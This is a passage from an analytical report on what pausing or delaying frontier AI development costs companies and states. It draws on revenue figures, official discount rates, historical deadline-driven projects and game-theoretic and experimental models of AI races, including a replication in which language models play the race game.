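If Opus 5.5 took first place in the ranking from OpenAI, the September pause was not the cause. The pause had begun only two days before Opus 5.5 came out, and two days without training could not have changed which models OpenAI was selling.

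OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November, $150 billion below the $1.4 trillion it had sought. *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026) links the shortfall partly to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. Discounting gives a rough idea of how much the pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, could have contributed. If they had delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by that long, a discount rate of 10% would have reduced the company's value by 0.7%, or about $10 billion. For discounting alone to explain the whole shortfall, investors would have had to expect all the profits more than a year late.

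The pauses might also have hurt the valuation by making investors think that OpenAI's models were hard to control or that regulation was coming. But $1.4 trillion was only what the company had hoped for, and the valuation it got was still 47% higher than in March.

OpenAI's revenue figures also need care because they are unaudited. Some came to the press from unnamed people. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the third-quarter figure to the company's president, Greg Brockman, speaking at a conference. Reports in September put annualized revenue near $70 billion, but Blake writes that the figure later came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. On a consistent measure, the company probably lost no revenue after the pauses, although comparing the September reports with November's figure would suggest a fall of more than a quarter.

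### A forced withdrawal at Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched them off for all its customers, then restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports this from the company's prospectus. A withdrawal ordered from outside is closer to an experiment, and more informative, than a voluntary one, because a company may choose to pause when it has little to lose.

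Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to 47%. thezvi lists several causes, including the success of OpenAI's Astra, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's own models, its rules on keeping customers' data, and the season. Growth would probably have slowed anyway after revenue more than doubled in three months. Customers who lost Fable 5 could also switch to an older Claude model, so the episode shows the effect of losing the company's best product, not its whole business.

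According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety work could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The company also tells investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and therefore its revenue. Lawyers draft such warnings to protect a company from later complaints, and these ones give no estimate of the possible loss.

### What one late month forfeits

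Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Delaying those models would have cost the company only the revenue they added, which is less than that share, because many of their customers had switched from an older Claude model and would have kept using it if the new one had been late.

Anthropic's published revenue figures allow a rough estimate of what a month's delay would cost. Its annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. October was the first full month of sales for Opus 5.5. If the model caused the whole increase, releasing it a month later would have cost the company a twelfth of $10 billion, or $0.83 billion. At the end-of-October rate, the company's total monthly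 revenue was $6.75 billion, about eight times as much.

Even $0.83 billion may be too high. An increase from $71 billion to $81 billion in a month is 14%, which at that rate would be 48% over a quarter. Anthropic had grown by 47% in the previous quarter with weaker models, so the new model did not visibly speed up growth, though it may have sustained it.

OpenAI's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.1 billion between the second and third quarters, or $0.37 billion per month. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have kept growth at that pace, each month without it cost about $0.37 billion. The missed projections give a higher figure. If the shortfall of nearly 20% was in revenue, OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a month less than planned, but one withheld model is unlikely to account for all of it.

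| One month | Amount |
|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's revenue, at the October 2026 rate | $6.75 billion |
| Revenue Anthropic added in October | $0.83 billion |
| All of OpenAI's revenue, at the November 2026 rate | $4.2 billion |
| Revenue OpenAI added per month in the third quarter | $0.37 billion |
| OpenAI's shortfall against its plan, if in revenue | about $1 billion |
| Faster review of a drug, at voucher prices | about $0.05 billion |

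The AI figures are revenue, but a company buying a voucher compares the voucher's price with profit. Serving more customers takes more computing power, so a developer keeps only part of the revenue a new model adds. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss includes spending on future models, so it does not mean that OpenAI loses money on each new customer.

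A successful AI model resembles a drug with a very short patent. If a model sells well for about six months before a better one replaces it on a fixed date, a month's delay permanently removes a month of its best sales. With T equal to half a year and a discount rate of 10%, the formula for drugs implies that only 5% of the loss comes from receiving money later. Even at a rate of 30%, the share is 14%. The developer's patience therefore hardly affects the cost of a single late model, since nearly all of the loss comes from the fixed date on which the model becomes outdated.

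A pause in training can be more expensive, because it may delay every later model too. If Anthropic's monthly revenue grows by $0.83 billion each month, and a pause delays that growth by a month, the company earns $0.83 billion less in every later month while the growth lasts. Over a year, that adds up to about $10 billion. The company could reduce the loss by catching up, for example if researchers used the pause to plan better training runs.

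Idle equipment also costs money. Anthropic owes almost $6 billion a month under its contracts for computing power and other purchases, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. If a month's pause left a tenth of that capacity unused, the company would waste about $0.6 billion. It would waste less if it could use those computers to serve customers or run safety tests.

These sums are small relative to a company's value. Anthropic's share price at its listing implied a value of about $1.1 trillion. Delaying all its future profits by one month would reduce that value by 0.8%, or about $9 billion, at a discount rate of 10%. By the same method, the postponement of at least six weeks that it announced on 30 November would cost about $13 billion, or 1.1%. That is too little to detect on a day when the shares rose by about 8% in early trading.

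## How states value time, and what a national deadline does

Some officials see AGI development as a race between nations. Judging by the discount rates governments apply to public projects, states should be more patient than firms or investors. But national leaders may still hurry because they will soon face an election or believe the race will be over by a certain date.

### Official discount rates

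British civil servants appraise public spending and regulation with a manual called the Green Book. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the standard discount rate for these appraisals at 3.5% a year after inflation. Of this, 2 percentage points reflect economic growth, because people will be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them. Another point allows for catastrophes that appraisals normally leave out. Only the remaining half point is pure impatience.

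The rate drops to 3% for effects more than 30 years away and to 2.5% after 75 years, because nobody knows what the right figures will be by then. For effects on health and life it is 1.5% from the start. An extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so the Treasury leaves out the allowance for growth.

In an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a standard rate of 3%. They also proposed 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that bring the largest benefits when the country is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Testing AI systems to prevent a national disaster has a similar purpose, so a government that accepted this argument could justify a very low rate for such testing. In September 2026 the Treasury said it would cut the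 standard rate to 3% (Parashuraman, Reuters).

The United States has changed its discount rates twice in recent years. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, agencies use both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents society's preference for having things sooner, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Biden administration adopted a main rate of 2% in November 2023. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version.

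The same order requires agencies to offset the costs of new rules. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, discounts those costs at 7% a year. An ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins one year after the base date and $163 million if it begins three years after. A high discount rate therefore makes it look cheaper to postpone a safety rule and more expensive to postpone a product.

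The table applies these rates to the testing example, in which a developer with no rival faces a 10% chance of disaster and testing halves that chance about every four months.

| Official yearly rate | Use | Value lost in three months | Best delay with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proposed British rate for social insurance | 0.4% | 15.6 months |
| 2% | Main American rate adopted in 2023 | 0.5% | 13.9 months |
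| 3% | New British standard rate, lower American rate | 0.7% | 11.6 months |
| 3.5% | Previous British standard rate | 0.9% | 10.7 months |
| 7% | Higher American rate | 1.7% | 6.7 months |

At any of these rates, a government with no rival would test for more than six months. But the rates are for civil servants comparing roads, hospitals and regulations, and a president deciding whether to race another country doesn't have to use them.

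### How far ahead leaders look

The United States elects a president every four years, and Britain must hold a general election at least every five. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American election cycle gives the ruling party a reason to favour short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interests.

Suppose a leader expects to stay in office another four years and cares only about what happens in that time. If the chance of losing office is constant over time, it adds 25 percentage points to the leader's annual discount rate. With an official rate of 3%, the total is 28%, close to a venture capitalist's target return, and a three-month delay reduces the prize's value to the leader by 6.8% instead of 0.7%. Leaders who face no elections may look further ahead, although old age or fear of a coup could shorten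 their horizons too.

Scholars of international relations have long studied how leaders weigh the future. Monica Duffy Toft's *Issue Indivisibility and Time Horizons as Rationalist Explanations for War* (2006) argues that time horizons can help explain why states fight when both would do better to bargain. Philip Streich and Jack Levy's *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (2007) criticises political scientists for assuming that leaders discount at a constant rate. Experiments suggest that people instead have a present bias, like that of the founder who breaks a promise to test. Streich and Levy show that this bias makes it harder for two states to keep an agreement.

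In a simple example, two states each earn 3 a year by keeping an agreement. If one cheats, it earns 5 in the first year, but the other retaliates and both earn 1 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 3%, a state would cheat only if present bias made it give future payoffs less than about 3% of their normal weight. At the leader's rate of 28%, it would cheat if that weight fell below about a third. A low official rate could therefore protect an agreement against even a very strong present bias, but only if leaders used it.

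A long horizon can make a state harder to deal with. David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that short horizons often lead established powers to cooperate with rising ones. Trade and diplomatic help bring benefits now, while any threat from the rising power is uncertain and many years away. The rising power is glad to wait, since it expects to be stronger later. Competition becomes more likely when the established power starts worrying about the long run.

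If a country expects a rival's success to cost it $1 trillion in 20 years, that loss is worth about $550 billion today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and less than $4 billion at 28%. A patient country, which has the lower rate, therefore has far more reason to race now to prevent the loss. It refuses to wait three months because it cares about the distant future, though the refusal may look like impatience.

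### How a deadline changes the cost of waiting

A perceived deadline is a date after which an actor believes most of the prize will be lost. Unlike a constant hazard, it makes delay matter very little until time runs short, when further delay can lose the actor most of the prize.

Suppose a state expects to finish a project m months before the date it fears. Projects run early or late, so the finishing time varies around that expectation in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of σ months. If the state adds d months of testing, the chance of missing the date is

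Φ((d − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. The table takes a project due six months early, with a standard deviation of three months, and assumes that a state that misses the date gets nothing.

| Months of testing | Chance of missing the date | Loss of expected prize compared with no testing |
|---|---|---|
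| 0 | 2% | none |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 16% | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 49% |
| 9 | 84% | 84% |

None of these losses comes from discounting. But an observer who didn't know about the deadline might see the state refuse a three-month delay and conclude that it discounts the future at about 60% a year.

If the project were expected to finish 18 months before the deadline instead of six, adding three months of testing would leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. The state would lose only about 0.7% from the delay, at an official discount rate of 3% a year.

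The deadline also changes how much testing is worthwhile. In the testing example, a perfectly patient state with six months to spare should do almost no testing, because the first month of it makes a safe release about 1.7% more likely but reduces the chance of finishing in time by 2.6%. With 12 months to spare, the state should test for nearly five months, and with 18 months, for nearly ten.

Believing in a deadline that is too early can therefore greatly increase the risk of disaster. If officials think they have six months to spare when they have 18, they will release a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. With the correct date, they would have tested until the chance was about 2%. They would consider the early release prudent, because by their own figures a three-month test would have lost a seventh of the prize.

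Officials can also exaggerate how much a country would lose by missing the deadline. If it would lose only a fifth of the prize by finishing late, three months of testing would reduce the expected prize by less than 3%. Officials need separate evidence that the deadline is early and that missing it would mean losing the whole prize.

Most of the dates officials fear are guesses, and presenting a rough guess as a firm date makes long delays look much worse than they are. Suppose the officials' best guess is still six months after completion, but with a standard deviation of a year. The chance of missing the date is then 31% even without testing. Six months of testing raises this to 50%, which reduces the expected prize by 27% instead of 49%.

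The people who name a date may gain from choosing an early one. A minister can use it to ask for a larger budget, and a company can use it to ask for lighter rules. Nobody can prove the date wrong until it has passed, and by then a new date may have replaced it.

### The German bomb

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and several leading physicists had stayed in Germany. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb because they doubted it could produce one in time for the war.

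The Americans did not find this out for more than two years. In November 1944 Alsos, a US Army mission to investigate German research, seized papers in Strasbourg. The papers convinced the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

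The American programme, the Manhattan Project, did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb in August. The war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry, since American commanders planned to invade in November. President Truman was also due to meet Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July, and officials wanted a result by then. The army tested the first device on 16 July. Thunderstorms that morning could have washed radioactive dust onto nearby towns, but the army postponed the test by only an hour and a half.

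This history doesn't rule out that fear of Germany affected the pace, because other reasons for speed took over when that fear ended. But proof that a rival is far behind may not be enough to slow a project. By 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders would have struggled to explain stopping just short of success.

### Apollo and the end of the decade

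President Kennedy chose the deadline for landing on the Moon. In May 1961 he asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, during a launch rehearsal, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure and left a lot of flammable material inside, and the crew could not open the hatch, which swung inwards.

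Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the Apollo 1 fire that they had cared too much about the schedule. Investigators also found poor design and workmanship, which can occur without a deadline, so the deadline was probably one of several causes.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and the first crewed flight slipped 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. Astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the end-of-decade deadline. Much of the other work had continued during the delay, including the first flight of the Saturn V rocket. The lunar module was not ready to carry a crew until March 1969, so the landing might have had to wait for it even without the fire.

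A few months of fire-safety work before the rehearsal would therefore probably have done little harm. Kennedy's deadline also mattered less than it seemed. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on every flight, so the Americans would still have been first if they had landed in 1970. They would have missed the deadline but still gained most of the benefit of landing first.

### Dates in American and Chinese AI policy

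China's official dates are mainly targets. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 the whole economy and society are supposed to have entered a new "intelligent" stage. A country that reached 70% a year late would still get most of the benefit, so missing these dates by a short time would do little harm.

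The Trump administration published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025 but set no date for winning it. In an order that November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend. The 30-day limit leaves the department little time for its own tests.

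The most specific dates for AGI came from people in or close to the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States needed a healthy lead over China. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Both forecasts relied on the rapid and fairly steady improvement in AI models. Progress since then has made such forecasts harder to dismiss, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people that its products will soon be extremely powerful.

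We can tell little from trends in ability about whether the country that comes second would lose most of the prize. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as arguing that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not when China might succeed or that the United States could not catch up.

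Several scholars doubt that AI development is a race with a finish line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with no single breakthrough that settles who has won. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) draws on earlier industrial revolutions to argue that countries gained most by spreading a new technology widely, even if others had invented it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence.

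The lead among AI models changes often, which supports the sceptics. But the case for a national deadline depends almost entirely on the possibility of a system that could rapidly improve itself. Nobody has yet observed such a system, and neither the history of electricity nor the recent rankings would be a reliable guide to its effects.

### When self-interest favours a pause

A self-interested state might prefer to pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

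A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing state's system is safe, 85%, and P is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. In this model, σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If the rival races, the state should pause only if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × P − 1

With two equal states, a winner that takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

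Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. That state pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, because it can slow down and still hope to win. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because speed is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, a cautious leader faces a reckless follower, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

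A smaller prize for coming first makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause between equal states becomes stable at a C of only 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

The results depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, equal states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 to sustain a joint pause. The model also leaves out time. Roussel and colleagues suggest that if it included time, states would pause until further safety was worth less than the better chance of being first. A leader's horizon would then matter, because a president who ignored everything after the next election would assign a C of zero to a catastrophe expected later.

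Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would raise their estimate of C. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. In one poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than the paper implies. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

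Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. His analysis for the research organisation RAND also has two players, the United States and China. Both would have the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the single-round version each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

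Two players who meet repeatedly can normally deter cheating by threatening to punish it later. The threat fails if one breakthrough could end the game, or if both sides know when it will end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also for RAND, explains the second case. In the last round neither state can punish the other later, so both accelerate. Since they will accelerate then anyway, threatening to do so can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. A deadline that both sides believe in can therefore end cooperation years before it arrives. If the number of rounds is unknown, patient states can cooperate.

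Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which AGI might arrive in any round. While they wait, both states earn something from ordinary progress in AI. In the simplest version each state commits itself to steady or accelerated development until AGI arrives. If g is the chance of arrival in each round, steady development by both is stable when

g/(1 − g) × (expected gain from accelerating alone − shared cost of the added risk) < C − F

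In this model, C is a state's payoff per round while both develop steadily, and F is its payoff if it alone accelerates. If accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 16 and a loss of 6 from the added risk, and C exceeds F by 2, then steady development is stable as long as the chance of AGI is below one in six per round. With yearly rounds, two governments that expect AGI in about ten years could both keep developing steadily. If they came to believe that AGI had an even chance of arriving this year, both would accelerate, even though the gain and the risk were unchanged.

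The example assumes that steady development yields more in the meantime, perhaps because a crash programme is expensive. If faster development brought better products and more revenue, F would exceed C, and a distant date would no longer be enough to deter the two states from racing.

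## Models that use the length of the race instead of a discount rate

In RAND's repeated models, two states play a series of rounds that may end when AGI arrives. In another group of models, the number of steps to the finish is set in advance, and faster developers get there sooner. These models have no discount rate, and whether developers hurry depends largely on how long the race is. The later studies in this group draw on the model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built in *To regulate or not*.

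### One round and the whole race

Two developers each have to complete W rounds of work. In every round, each developer chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs c, while unsafe development avoids this cost and is s times as fast. In each round, the developers also split a benefit b from their existing products in proportion to their speeds.

Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Two safe developers each get 2 and pay 1 for safety, leaving 1. If only one is safe, the unsafe developer gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 1.6, or 0.6 after paying for safety. Two unsafe developers keep 2 each. Customers may find out about unsafe work and reject the product for that round, in which case a safe rival gets the whole benefit.

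The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round. Two safe developers each average B/(2W) per round from the prize. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, so it averages sB/W per round from the prize before allowing for the setback. The table shows the results for B = 10,000, p = 60% and a 10% chance per round that customers find out.

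| Average payoff per round | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a safe rival | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe, with an unsafe rival | 30.8 | 0.80 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 50 a round to each of two safe developers, whose ordinary income is only 1 a round. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. In the long race, the prize adds at most 0.015 a round, so unsafe work puts ordinary income at risk for very little gain, and each developer does better by being safe. The prize per round, B/W, equals the ordinary benefit b when the race lasts 2,500 rounds.

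The model has no discount rate, but the averaging makes speed valuable in itself. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but it counts for 1.5 times as much because they finish in two thirds of the time. A constant discount rate would have to be 122% a year to give the earlier prize the same advantage if the safe race lasted one year, and 12% a year if it lasted ten. Averaging makes sense if developers can start another race as soon as one ends. If the prize can be won only once, averaging amounts to assuming that developers in short races are extremely impatient.

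### When unsafe development spreads

To find out which behaviour becomes common, Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. Some are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous choice.

In a short race, developers as a group earn more from safe work when

p > 1 − 1/s

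but safe behaviour tends to spread only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because unsafe developers win more prizes. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total.

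With s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, they argue that enforcing safety would do more harm than good. But the lower threshold exists only because the model averages the prize over the rounds. If developers counted the whole prize instead, safe work would be better for the group at any risk above zero, and unsafe work would still spread up to a risk of 67%. The case against regulating short, low-risk races therefore depends on how much more the prize is worth if it arrives sooner.

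The upper threshold rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five, because there is a greater chance that one of them is unsafe and wins. In a short race, the thresholds do not change if the setback also hits the safe rival, because a safe developer that has already lost the prize can lose only its small income from each round. Because that income is small, customers who reject an unsafe product for one round also do little to deter unsafe work.

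In long races, developers can instead take fewer risks than would be best for them as a group. If customers never find out about unsafe work, developers as a group earn more from it than from safe work at any risk below 50%, but conditionally safe developers tend to prevail once the risk exceeds 25%. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to customers and the public. A regulator who counted that harm would have less reason, or perhaps no reason, to encourage risk-taking.

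### Developers with unequal connections

In the simulation by Han and colleagues, any developer can race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead put up to 1,024 developers on networks where each one races and copies only its neighbours. A square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Unsafe work became much less common in short races on scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few. The range of risks that required regulation shrank but did not disappear.

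Developers with more connections take part in more races, and Cimpeanu and colleagues add up each developer's payoffs from all its races. A successful developer with many connections therefore earns far more than its neighbours, who tend to copy it. In short races, these well-connected developers leaned towards safety. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared.

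They also made some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. In short races, this reduced unsafe work among the others too. In long races, one permanently safe developer in a thousand was usually enough to get everyone to work safely, even when the group would have earned more from unsafe work.

This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the reduction in unsafe work may not carry over to the most advanced AI, which only a handful of companies develop. Nearly all of them compete with one another, so their situation is closer to the original model than to a network of a thousand developers.

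### Why a random ending works like discounting

The race can also end at random instead of after a set number of rounds. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a payoff due in three rounds has about a 51% chance of arriving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). A perfectly patient player values that payoff the same as an impatient player, who takes off 20% for each round of waiting, would value it if it were guaranteed. The chance of continuing therefore acts as a discount factor, the number by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay.

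This is the constant hazard rate again, measured per round. A 20% chance of stopping corresponds to a continuous discount rate of about 22% per round, or 89% a year if each round lasts three months. If the player is also impatient, their own discount rate is added to this one, as r was added to h when a rival might arrive.

The equivalence holds for income that stops when the game ends, but not for a prize won at the end. A higher chance of stopping brings the prize closer and leaves fewer rounds in which to earn other income, so the prize matters more. Impatience makes the prize matter less, because it reduces the value of a later prize relative to income in the current round. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, call 0.8 the discount factor of their game, but it acts as one only for the income from each round,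 because the winner gets the full prize whenever the race stops.

### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Players raced in pairs, with each player acting as a company. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the example above, except that customers could not find out.

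The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected payoff if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe |
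|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how often people chose unsafe, although it cut the payoff from constant unsafe play by three quarters. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison in advance and expected more safe choices at 90%. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect their choices in the race, but found no clear link. The 10% group, which was added later, chose unsafe somewhat more often than the other two.

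Some unsafe choices made sense even at 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize instead of half, at a 10% risk of losing everything. Against a rival who was always unsafe, however, a player did better by staying just behind. Starting safe and then copying the rival would earn 16.6 on average with no risk of a setback, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe throughout. In a real race, a developer that came second would seldom escape the risks it had taken.

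The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals, with the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubling after the rival had made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is much weaker. In one analysis, being a step further behind went with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen safe. In another, which left out each player's first choice, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice were lower for those further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so confirming the effect of falling behind would require a new experiment.

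The experiment also cannot show how impatience affects safety. Every player faced the same 20% chance of stopping, and the whole session took about 20 minutes. Unlike in the original model, an unsafe choice did not end the race sooner. Safe players therefore risked losing the prize but did not have to wait longer for it.

Varying the 20% would not solve this problem, because it would also change the number of rounds and the importance of the prize. A better test would delay payment of the prize by, say, a week for each safe choice, and compare the results with those of a group with no delay. Continuous-time models can vary the discount rate directly, but they are not experiments.

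### The race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models as players, keeping the same payoffs, prize and 20% chance of stopping. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people.

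OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but behaved differently. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns, and all eleven occurred among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose it 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest the pattern reversed because unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who make many of them tend to be in the lead.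 GPT-5.4-nano made the unsafe choice about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. A model that doesn't know its position in the race can't respond sensibly to falling behind.

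Language models are even less suited than people to a test of impatience, because a model has no use for £2 now or in a month, whereas a person is at least slightly worse off for having to wait. An experiment that postponed the prize would show only how the models respond to a description of delay.

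## Whether patience favours caution when a disaster would hit every rival

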